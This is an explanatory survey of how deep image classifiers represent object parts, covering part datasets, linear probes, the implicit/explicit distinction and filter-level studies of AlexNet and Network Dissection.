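# Implicit and explicit part representations in deep networks, and whether they can be interpreted

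## Object parts and image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as hammer, ram or acoustic guitar. Most modern classifiers are deep networks, which pass the image through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the last layer usually gives the right category. Researchers often train on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its labels name whole objects but not their parts, such as handles, horns and strings.

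A network may still learn to represent such parts in its hidden layers, the ones between the image and the answer, because parts help to tell objects apart. This is an implicit part representation. For an explicit one, engineers build a stage into the model whose outputs each stand for a part and feed the decision. Computer vision researchers have looked for parts in hidden layers for more than a decade, and some have argued that classifiers built around named parts are harder to fool and easier to explain.

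### From pixels to feature maps and patch tokens

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small arrays of weights, often three positions wide and three high. The network places a filter over one spot in the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by a fixed step and repeats the calculation. Many networks then change negative results to zero. The result at each spot is the filter's activation there, and the activations at all spots form a feature map, which shows roughly where the filter's pattern occurs.

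The next layer's filters run over the whole stack of feature maps instead of pixels, so they can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. Pooling between layers merges neighbouring activations, which makes the maps smaller. Finally, the network converts the last maps into a probability for each category.

Each activation depends on a limited region of the original image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width. If layer 1 has filters of width k₁ that move in steps of s₁, layer 2 has k₂ and s₂, and so on, the width in pixels is

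r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Three layers with filters of width 3 and steps of 1 have a receptive field 7 pixels across. If the first layer moves in steps of 2 instead, the field is 11 pixels across, because each later layer adds twice as many pixels to its width. In deep networks the field quickly grows to cover much of the image, but the pixels in it do not all affect the output equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels' influence follows a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

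Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, point out that a filter's receptive field in the upper layers is a square, usually far larger than a part such as an ear and the wrong shape for a leg, and that the filter may be responding to something off-centre. A strong activation therefore shows that the filter's pattern is somewhere in the square, but doesn't identify the pattern.

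The vision transformer does not use this machinery. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a language-processing design that works on sequences of words, to squares cut from an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 squares. Each square holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours), which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector. The model then adds a second learned vector that marks the square's position. The result is a patch token, which each layer updates. One extra token, which belongs to no square, collects information for the final classification.

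The tokens exchange information through attention. An attention step scores how well each token matches every token in the sequence, turns that token's scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to it the weighted average of all the tokens' contents. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested range from 12 layers in the smallest to 32 in the largest.

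Each layer of a convolutional network has the neighbourhood structure of the image built in. In a vision transformer, attention spans the whole image from the first layer, and the position vectors initially carry no information about which squares are adjacent, so the model has to learn this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this takes many images. Trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but they matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. Attention also affects the study of parts, because each patch token belongs to a known square, but after a few layers its content may have come from anywhere in the image.

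### Semantic parts, discriminative patches and geometric components

A semantic part is a region of an object that people recognise and name, such as a wheel, a head or a handle. This definition does not depend on whether the region is useful to a classifier.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) looked for discriminative patches, which are image regions that occur often yet look different from the rest of the visual world. These patches are crops of varying size, unlike the fixed squares of a transformer. They grouped random crops from unlabelled photographs by similarity and trained a simple detector for each group, using crops from thousands of random internet photographs as counterexamples. They then ran the detectors on a second set of images, formed new groups from the five strongest matches of each, and repeated the process,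 swapping the two sets, until the groups stopped changing. The program was not given a list of parts to find. The patches it ranked highest included horse legs and horse muzzles, but also whole plates and the corner of a train, which has no everyday name. Conversely, "wall" is an everyday name, but walls make poor discriminative patches because most of them are plain.

A filter in a network that repeatedly responds to the same sort of region may be detecting a semantic part, or just a patch that is useful for classification. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues distinguish these possibilities, and much of the dispute over hidden part representations is about which of them a given experiment has found.

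Geometric components are another kind of part, defined by shape alone. In *Recognition-by-Components*, the psychologist Irving Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise an object by splitting it into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, at the places where its surface turns sharply inward. He called these volumes geons. Each geon is the solid traced by a flat shape as it sweeps along an axis. The shape has straight or curved edges and one of three degrees of symmetry; as it moves, it keeps its size, grows, or grows and then shrinks; and the axis is straight or curved. These options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. Biederman chose these contrasts because a viewer can distinguish them by the edges in a flat image from almost any angle.

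Biederman compared geons to phonemes, about 44 of which are enough to form all the words of English. The same geons can form different objects depending on their arrangement. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc across the top makes a pail. He argued that a viewer who can recover two or three geons and their arrangement can recognize an object quickly, even when much of it is hidden. His theory concerns human vision, and he limited it to the first rapid recognition of things with definite boundaries, which include chairs but not sand.

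Geons and semantic parts often coincide, as with the handle of a cup, but not always. Biederman reports that people agree almost unanimously on where the components of an unfamiliar nonsense object begin and end, whereas calling one of them a handle requires some idea of what the object is for. One of the datasets described below labels the left side of a car as a part, though it is hardly a separate volume.

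### How older vision models used parts

Vision researchers wanted to use parts because they often vary less than whole objects, as wheels do compared with cars, and often look much the same when the object changes pose. *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a contorted cat, whose head may be easy to find even though no template of a whole cat fits it. When an animal is far away, its parts blur but its outline is still visible. The detector therefore scored the head, torso, legs and whole body separately and could leave out any that it failed to find. On six kinds of animal, it reached a mean average precision (a standard score for detectors) of 41.4, against 37.3 for the best earlier system. The team marked the body parts by hand for training, and the resulting dataset, PASCAL-Part, is still in use.

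The best-known part models of the time managed without such labels. They go back to an idea of the early 1970s, the pictorial structure, in which springs connect the parts of an object so that it can deform. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, turned this into the deformable part model. A coarse root filter covers the whole object, and smaller part filters cover details at twice the resolution. These filters work on hand-designed features, which record the directions of edges in each small cell of the image. For a given position of the root, the score is

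score = root match + Σ over parts of max (part match − spring cost) + constant

where the maximum runs over all placements of the part, and the spring cost is a quadratic function of its displacement from its usual place. A part can wander from that place if the match there is good enough to pay for it.

Training needed only a box around each object. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues explain in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (2013) that their program put eight parts on the regions where the root filter was most active. It then alternated between finding the best placement of the parts in each training image and refitting the filters to those placements. Labelling parts by hand takes time, and it can be unclear what the right parts are, as in their example of a sofa. In the earlier article, they also said that hand labels could make a detector worse if people picked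 parts that were poor for detection.

The parts of such a model are closer to discriminative patches than to semantic parts, although some fall on a pedestrian's head or shoulder. Chen and colleagues objected that parts chosen to separate an object from its background often do not help recover its anatomy.

Deep networks then replaced part models because they were more accurate. The two approaches are less separate than they seem, however. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) showed that each step of a deformable part model has an equivalent convolutional layer. Its version, which used learned features instead of hand-designed ones, clearly outperformed the older models. Some later deep classifiers used parts again. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues,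 2022), for example, classifies objects from part masks, which are maps of which pixels belong to which part.

### Deciding what counts as a part

The broadest attempt so far to label object parts is PartImageNet++, which has part masks for 100 photographs in each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present it in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. They built it so that they could use part labels in training an ImageNet classifier.

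For most categories, the team began with Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its entry for hammer lists a handle, a striker and a hammerhead as parts. If Wikidata had no clear list, volunteers said which parts mattered to them in recognising the object. They chose head, body, foot and tail for most four-legged animals, and added the horn for the ram. Nobody could divide the flatworm into parts, so the team treated the whole animal as one part, and its part mask is just its outline.

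Other rules were meant to keep the work manageable. The parts had to cover the whole object, and each category was to have roughly three to eight. A maraca has only two obvious parts, a head and a stick, so the annotators split the stick into a joint and a handle. When two parts overlapped heavily, they labelled only the larger, which is why the acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no strings. A horn lies inside the head, so the team allowed the masks to overlap and recorded that one part includes the other. The dataset has 317 such relations across 201 categories.

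PartImageNet (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an older dataset, labels the same animals differently. It sorts 158 ImageNet classes into 11 groups and gives each group a single list of parts. Since some mammals have horns and others do not, it has no horn label and counts horn pixels as head. Its car parts are body, tire and side mirror, which Li and colleagues replaced with windows, wheels and five separate sides. Such choices affect what an experiment can find. A unit (a single filter or neuron) that responded only to horns would look like a bad head detector under PartImageNet's labels.

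Even with an agreed list of parts, annotators can draw the boundaries between them differently. He and colleagues concede that no rule could make all annotators separate head from body in the same place. They assigned each group of animals or objects to one team of annotators, while Li and colleagues had one person annotate all 100 images of a category. This makes the masks more consistent, but each category then reflects one person's judgement. Inspectors checked ten images per category and sent the whole category back if two of those images failed.

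| Dataset | Object categories | Part categories | Images | Part masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 363,500 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 112,000 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 | 406,400 |

The counts in the table come from Li et al., but He et al. put PASCAL-Part at 10,000 images, about half the table's figure. Part categories are specific to each object, so a cat's head and a bird's head count as two. Grouping the labels reduces PartImageNet's 609 part categories to 40. PartImageNet++ averages about 3.3 parts per object, near the bottom of the team's target range.

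PartImageNet++ stands out for its breadth. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, points out that 118 of PartImageNet's 158 classes are animals. Results on heads and tails may not carry over to radios and guitars. The wider coverage took 50 annotators some 8,000 hours, or about five minutes for each newly annotated image, even though the team reused PartImageNet's masks for 90 categories. All the images come from ImageNet's training set, so the masks can only test a classifier trained on ImageNet in the usual way on photographs that were in its training data.

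## What makes a part representation implicit or explicit

Two researchers who agree on what a wheel is, and who have a mask for every wheel in a set of photographs, can still disagree about whether a classifier represents wheels implicitly, explicitly or not at all. The two words run four questions together:

- Can a simple decoder read the part? A decoder is a separate program that takes a network's hidden activations and predicts something from them, such as whether a region shows a wheel.
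- Does one unit carry the part, so that its activation alone separates wheels from everything else?
- Does a stage of the model stand for parts by design?
- Must the decision pass through that stage?

The same network's part representation can be explicit in one sense and implicit in another. Computer vision took these terms from several fields, which used them to address different questions.

### Where the two words come from

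In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr defined a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", together with the rules for doing so. For example, Arabic numerals write thirty-seven as 37, which makes explicit how it breaks down into powers of ten. Binary numerals write it as 100101, which does the same for powers of two. A reader of Arabic numerals sees at once that 1,000 is a power of ten, but has to work out whether 4,096 is a power of two. In binary, the reverse is true. Both notations specify the whole number and differ only in which facts about it are easy to read off. Marr thought this difference mattered a great deal in practice, since multiplication is easy in Arabic numerals and very hard in Roman ones.

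In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed judging how explicit a piece of information is by the computation a system needs to retrieve it. He later illustrated the idea with the number five. The numeral 5 gives the number directly, whereas "the fifth root of 3125" requires the reader to calculate it. On this account, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader, because someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the answer without calculating it.

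According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, held that a system represents a content explicitly only if a distinct physical unit encodes it. Kirsh called this the structural view and his own the process view, according to *Explicitness with psychological ground*. That paper defends a compromise, which keeps a structural condition but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Steiner adds that a system may store a content in one place, spread it over a pattern of units, or use the same units for several contents at once, and he warns against equating explicitness with any one of these.

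Some experiments supported the hope of finding one cell for each thing seen. Marr recounts that in 1953 Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire when a small dark disc moves about in front of them, and suggested that they were "bug detectors". By 1972 Barlow believed that describing what single nerve cells do would be enough to understand how the brain works. Marr lost his early enthusiasm for this view. He argued that finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother would not explain why the cell exists or how the brain builds it from the outputs of earlier cells. Similarly, finding a unit in a classifier that responds to wheels would not explain why the unit exists or how the network builds it from earlier units.

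DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, moved the question from single cells to whole populations. About a million nerve cells carry signals out of the eye, so one can treat each glimpse as a point in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension for each cell's firing rate. All possible views of one man's face, Joe's, form a curved surface in this space, and all views of Sam's face form another. In the eye, the two surfaces resemble two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. DiCarlo and Cox write that the retinal representation "implicitly contains the information" needed to tell Joe from Sam, because the surfaces never cross, but no flat plane separates all views of Joe from all views of Sam.

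Later stages of the visual system make an object's category easier to read from neural activity. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage in monkeys, DiCarlo and his collaborators could read the category from about 200 neurons with linear classifiers, which only add up weighted firing rates and compare the total with a threshold. This worked even when the object changed position and size. More powerful classifiers did not do substantially better, and the same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population from V1, an early stage. The late representation, rather than the classifier, therefore explains the success. The population was readable without any single neuron having to ignore changes in position or size.

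In their work on PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues use "implicit" in almost the opposite sense. During training, they attach small extra layers to a classifier to predict part masks from its hidden features. They describe the features as "implicit representations of part segmentation results" provided that the extra layers are "simple enough". A simple decoder can therefore read the parts they call implicit, whereas DiCarlo and Cox use the word for information that a simple decoder can't read. If a linear classifier can read wheels from a layer, that layer represents wheels fairly explicitly by Marr's or Kirsh's standard. By Li and colleagues' standard, it represents them only implicitly, because no stage of the finished classifier has the job of representing wheels. The difference is one of vocabulary, but readers can easily mistake a result from one field for support for a claim in another.

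### Why the decoder has to be limited

The decoder must be "simple enough" because a photograph already contains all the information about its visible parts. The annotators of PartImageNet++ found the parts by looking at the photographs. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on the annotators' masks, and it finds parts in photographs that nobody has annotated. If that network counts as a decoder, then raw pixels are a part representation, and so is any hidden layer from which a program could reconstruct the image. With no limit on the decoder, nearly every layer of every network would represent wheels, even if the network were untrained.

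Measuring the amount of information in a layer does not help either. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point to a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the fact of interest, such as whether there is a wheel, let Y be the image, and let Z be a hidden layer that the network computes from the image alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

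where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A layer can lose information about the wheel but never add any. By this measure the best part representation is the photograph itself, and the rest of the network can only make it worse.

Alain and Bengio use a picture of a lion to show that measuring the amount of information leaves out how easily it can be used. They compare the image with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the image. A network's layers can similarly put information into a form that later steps can use.

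Researchers who study language models ran into the same difficulty. *Pareto Probing* (2020) reports an earlier proof that, under a weak assumption, a model's hidden representation of a sentence contains as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. It concludes that a decoder chosen purely for accuracy reveals nothing about the representation, only about the sentence. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises the practical concern that a sufficiently flexible decoder with enough training data can memorise any task, whatever model it is attached to. Someone who trains such a decoder on wheel masks may therefore measure what the decoder has learned about wheels rather than what the model represents.

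The usual remedy is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on frozen hidden activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. In the version of Alain and Bengio, the probe takes the activations h of one layer and computes

softmax(W·h + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b are the only numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's own weights stay as they are. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which one can place at many points in a machine without changing how it runs. Fitting a probe is also a convex problem, which means that the training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

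They tried this on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, with probes that predicted the ImageNet category. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell almost continuously in between. By the inequality above, the deeper layers cannot have held more information about the category, so the information must have become easier to read. These probes used the average of each feature map over the whole image, which discards location. To look for parts, a researcher can instead apply the same probe at every position of the feature map, or to every patch token, and have it predict which part is there.

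A linear probe can overstate what a network has learned from training. In Alain and Bengio's small digit-recognition network, random weights alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. To show that training on object labels taught a network about wheels, researchers therefore need to run the same probe on an untrained copy and on the raw pixels. On very large layers, a probe can have millions of inputs and may fit the quirks of its training images, so Alain and Bengio reduced the number of inputs.

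A simple decoder does not have to be linear. One argument for using a linear decoder is that the final layer of a classifier is usually linear. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) generalises this argument and proposes that the model's architecture should limit the probe's complexity, so that the probe measures how much information a given component could use. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum, so a linear probe roughly measures what one filter in the next layer could pick up. Another approach is to report how complex a decoder has to be to reach a given accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can read it, and how complex the decoder that extracts it is.

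Li and colleagues' extra layers are small, but they are not linear probes. They have about 4.5 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million in the classifier. Parameter count is a poor measure of simplicity, though, because a linear map from the 2,048 feature maps of ResNet-50's last block to the dataset's 3,308 part categories and the background would need about 6.8 million. The more important differences from a linear probe are that the extra layers are trained together with the classifier and that some of them carry features from deep layers back to shallower ones. A good part mask at a shallow layer may therefore depend heavily on a deeper layer. The success of the extra layers shows that the features can support part masks, but it is weaker evidence about any one layer than a linear probe on frozen activations would be.

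### Two small codes

A layer with just two units is enough to show how a part can be readable without having a unit of its own, and how it can be present without being linearly readable. Let w be 1 if a region shows a wheel and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the same for a window. In the first code, the activations of the two units are

h₁ = w + v and h₂ = w − v

In the second, h₁ = v, and h₂ is the exclusive-or of the two parts, which is 1 if exactly one part is present and 0 otherwise.

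| Wheel (w) | Window (v) | Sum-and-difference code (h₁, h₂) | Exclusive-or code (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the sum-and-difference code, neither unit stands for the wheel. The value h₁ = 1 occurs with a wheel alone and with a window alone, and h₂ = 0 occurs when both parts are there and when neither is. A threshold on one unit gets at most three of the four cases right. But adding the two activations cancels the window:

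(h₁ + h₂)/2 = w

A linear probe finds these weights easily. This layer has no wheel unit, so on the structural view it does not explicitly represent the wheel. On the process view, the wheel is almost fully explicit, because retrieving it takes one addition and one division.

The code also still works after negative activations are set to zero, a common step. The −1 in the third row becomes 0, and h₁ + h₂ is then 2 whenever there is a wheel and at most 1 when there isn't, so a threshold of 1.5 still separates the two cases. Both parts can be read without error because there are two units for two parts. Superposition, in which a layer codes more features than it has dimensions, is a harder case and affects whether people can interpret what they find.

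The exclusive-or code also fully preserves the information about the wheel, since there is a wheel exactly when the two activations differ. But no linear decoder can recover it. Suppose one could, with weights a and b and a threshold t, so that a·h₁ + b·h₂ is above t when there is a wheel and at most t otherwise. The two rows with a wheel require b > t and a > t, so a + b > 2t. The row with neither part requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t and therefore a + b > t. But the row with only a window requires a + b ≤ t, which is a contradiction. On a graph, the two wheel cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two corners. The crumpled surfaces of DiCarlo and Cox present the same problem in many more dimensions.

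A slightly stronger decoder can recover w, since w = (h₁ − h₂)². One more layer of an ordinary network can also do this. One new unit computes h₁ − h₂ and another computes h₂ − h₁, each setting negative results to zero, and their sum is w. A linear probe can then read the wheel from the new layer, even though that layer has no information the previous one lacked. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that a layer lacks information about a part, and a linear probe may succeed on a later layer.

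Real networks show something like the first code. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's object labels. They tested how well its activations could locate seven kinds of marked point on cars, such as headlights. The best single filter for each point reached a mean average precision of 0.38. Clusters of similar activation patterns across all filters, found without part labels, reached 0.45, and a linear classifier trained on labelled points reached 0.58.

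A linear classifier should do at least as well as the best single filter, since it could give all its weight to that filter. The size of its advantage is more informative, and it varies a lot. For one kind of point on a car, the best filter scored 0.86 and the linear classifier 0.97, while for another the scores were 0.38 and 0.76. So some parts of a car nearly have a filter of their own, while others are represented across many filters.

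### Five systems against the four questions

The remaining two questions concern how engineers built the model. The table applies all four questions to the main kinds of system in research on object parts. A plain ResNet learns only from object labels. A self-supervised transformer learns from unlabeled images and needs an added classifier to name objects. Li and colleagues train hidden layers with part labels, using extra layers that they discard after training. A prototype network compares image regions with learned examples and classifies the image from the similarity scores. A two-stage named-part model first predicts part masks and then classifies the object from them.

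| System | Can a simple decoder read the parts? | Does one unit carry a part? | Does a stage stand for parts by design? | Must the decision pass through it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | Needs testing | Needs testing | No | There is no such stage |
| Self-supervised transformer | Needs testing | Needs testing | No | There is no such stage |
| Network with part labels on its hidden layers | Yes, if the training works | Not necessarily | Only during training | No |
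| Prototype network | Needs testing for semantic parts | One score per prototype, which may not match a semantic part | Yes, but the parts have no names | Yes |
| Two-stage named-part model | Yes, if the part masks are accurate | Yes, one output map per part | Yes, with names | Yes |

Filling in the first two columns for a network that learned without part labels requires experiments. The last two follow from the model's design, so anyone can check them before the model is trained. A ResNet has no wheel stage, even if a probe can detect wheels perfectly from its activations. In a model that does have a wheel stage, the output named "wheel" may not respond to wheels, or may respond to other things too. The output can also rely on evidence from elsewhere in the image, which is one reason to test the explanations of explicit models as well.

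A self-supervised transformer can encode a good deal of part structure without representing parts explicitly. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (Yang, Neskovic and colleagues, 2026) examines the directions along which the patch tokens of DINOv2, one such model, vary most. A single direction picks out the ears of cats, dogs and rabbits, and bicycle wheels match up with car wheels. But a standard transformer has no internal token dedicated to representing a region or a part, and Yang and colleagues regard making this latent structure explicit as an open problem.

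Their own model is a borderline case. It has a small set of extra tokens, called registers, and in each layer patches can exchange information only through them. The final output is the average of the registers, so any decision based on it depends on them. However, no label determines what a register stands for. After training, many registers respond to regions that resemble parts, though the design does not ensure this. The model has an explicit stage for regions of some kind, but measuring how closely those regions match semantic parts requires part masks.

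### Definitions

From here on, an *implicit part representation* is information about parts that a simple decoder can read from the hidden activations of a model with no stage assigned to parts. This follows Li and colleagues' usage rather than DiCarlo and Cox's. Li and colleagues' network with part labels on its hidden layers counts as implicit because the finished classifier has no part stage. So does a plain ResNet with one filter that responds to every wheel and nothing else, since nobody assigned the filter that role. The definition does not require the network to use the information. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

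An *explicit part representation* is a stage of the model whose outputs each stand for a part and feed the decision. A model still has an explicit part representation if a second route from image to answer bypasses this stage, but its decision may then depend very little on the parts. The last column of the table therefore covers how much the decision depends on the parts as a separate question.

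A *named-part model* has an explicit part representation, and its training labels determine which human part name belongs to each output. The two-stage model in the table is a named-part model, but a prototype network is not, even if someone can later name every prototype by looking at it.

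## Part detectors in convolutional networks

A plain classifier's design does not show whether it has units for parts, and the first researchers to address the question used visualisations. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the patterns that activate individual filters, and Simonyan and colleagues highlighted the areas of an image that mark it as a given kind of object. Both suggested that networks respond to semantic parts, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both teams relied on a few images. Over the next six years, other researchers tried to count the part detectors and work out how networks used them.

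The counts below come from an early generation of networks that is now obsolete, and they may not hold for current models. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and VGG-16 and InceptionV1 followed two years later. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 then replaced them, and vision transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision.

### From activation peaks to part detectors

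Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, the last with 256 filters. Their version had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect the 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL collection. It had seen boxes around whole objects but no part labels. From PASCAL-Part they took 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, after merging labels such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel" and dropping the smallest and rarest parts. They then tested each filter as a detector of each part:

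1. Every local peak in the filter's feature map becomes a detection, however weak it is. Its score is the activation at the peak, and its position is the centre of the receptive field.
2. A linear regressor turns the detection into a box. From the peak's position and the 3 × 3 block of activations around it, the regressor predicts the centre, width and height of the part. Each pair of filter and part has its own regressor, which the team trained on boxes fitted to the part masks.
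3. The detection is correct if its overlap with a true part box is at least 0.4. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Average precision then combines two things: how many of the true parts the filter finds, and how few false detections it makes. A perfect detector scores 100.
4. A genetic algorithm looks for a group of filters that works better than any single one. It starts with 200 random groups of about five filters, pools the detections within each group and scores the result by average precision. It then recombines and randomly alters the groups, favouring the better ones, for 100 generations.

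| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Best group, layer 5 | Filters in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 | 10 |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
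| Mean of 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if the best group of layer-5 filters scored above 30. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. They called the threshold generous and the result modest. They also tried a looser standard, which requires only that a group find more than half the instances of a part, regardless of false detections, and 71 parts met it. So for many parts, the filters fire on most instances but also on many other things.

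The human head is the clearest case of a part with its own filter, since no group of filters detected it better than a single one. Most other parts needed several filters, which often covered different appearances of the same part. Combining all 256 filters lowered the mean score to 9.2, because the irrelevant ones added false detections.

The regressor accounts for a large share of these scores. Without it, the mean for the best single filter in layer 5 drops from 19.0 to 6.1. With it, even layer 1, whose filters respond to simple edges and colours, passes the threshold of 30 on bottle bodies, horse torsos and cow torsos. The network received each object already cropped to its box, and a torso fills much of that box, so the regressor can probably locate the torso passably well from the position of a peak on almost any edge. High scores on at least these three of the 34 parts are therefore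 weak evidence that the network learned anything about parts.

Smaller parts are better evidence, because layer 1 does badly on them and the mean score for the best groups rises with depth, from 9.6 in layer 1 to 24.2 in layer 5. An AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's class labels reached 23.2, so training with boxes around objects made little difference. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as beaches, reached only 18.1. The deeper VGG-16 reached 26.1 after the same fine-tuning for object detection.

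### Which filters the network relied on

PASCAL-Part has no labels for many parts that a filter might detect, such as a car's door handle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had two expert annotators judge every combination of the 256 layer-5 filters and the 16 object types. For each combination, an annotator looked at the ten images of that object that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted, and said whether the regions in at least seven images showed the same thing.

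On average, 7% of the filters, or about 18, responded to a semantic part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass, and 10% to other things, mostly colours, textures, pieces of parts or several parts together. Most filters did not respond to anything identifiable. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. When both annotators judged the same filters, they gave the same type of answer 79% of the time.

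The annotators recognised 59 of the 105 labelled parts in at least one filter, and 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including bicycle spokes and a car's grille. Only 34 labelled parts emerged in the first test, partly because it used every photograph in the dataset, which is a much harder test than ten strong activations. Looking at only a few strong activations, as Zeiler and Fergus did, may also explain the optimism of 2014.

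To find out which filters mattered for recognition, the team set one filter's feature map to zero and measured how far the score for the correct object fell. For filter j,

δⱼ = mean over images of (score with all filters − score without filter j)

A filter counted as discriminative for an object if its δⱼ was more than twice the standard deviation of the values for all 256 filters. Only about 9 filters per object met this threshold. Removing those 9 together lowered an average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, whereas removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

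The annotators had judged 40% of these discriminative filters to respond to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% responded to other things, mainly pieces of parts or groups of them, and 18% to nothing identifiable. Semantic parts are thus heavily over-represented among the discriminative filters, but still account for a minority of them. The rest are closer to the discriminative patches of Singh and colleagues, which need not have names.

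In a last experiment, the team blacked out one part at a time in the photographs. Parts whose removal hurt recognition most also tended to have the best detectors, with a correlation of 0.65. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this as proof that networks learn the parts they need. Size complicates the matter, though. A part's importance had a correlation of 0.87 with its size, and its detection score had one of 0.7. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable then gives

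(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.12

so across all 105 parts, size explains nearly the whole relationship. A few small parts do fit the team's account, notably bicycle wheels and people's heads, which are important for recognition and have good detectors.

### Network Dissection

A second method scores units against pixel labels without training a regressor. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, merged several labelled datasets into one collection with 1,197 concepts, 234 of them parts. For each unit k, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image and kept the region above that level, Mₖ. They then compared this region with the labelled region L_c of each concept c:

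overlap = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

The sums are over images, and the bars denote the number of pixels. A unit counts as a detector of the concept it overlaps with most, if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the labelled heads had the same total area, only about 8% of that area would need to overlap. But a unit restricted to its strongest 0.5% of positions cannot cover much of a common concept, so a low overlap does not always mean a poor match. When Zhou and colleagues showed people the image patches that activated part units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 75% of the votes accepted the automatic label, compared with 88% for labels written by people.

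AlexNet had no part units in its first two convolutional layers, and 13, 17 and 16 in the third, fourth and fifth. The 16 in the fifth layer are about 6% of its 256 units. This figure is not comparable with the 7% from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, because theirs is an average per kind of object and different filters may respond to parts of different objects.

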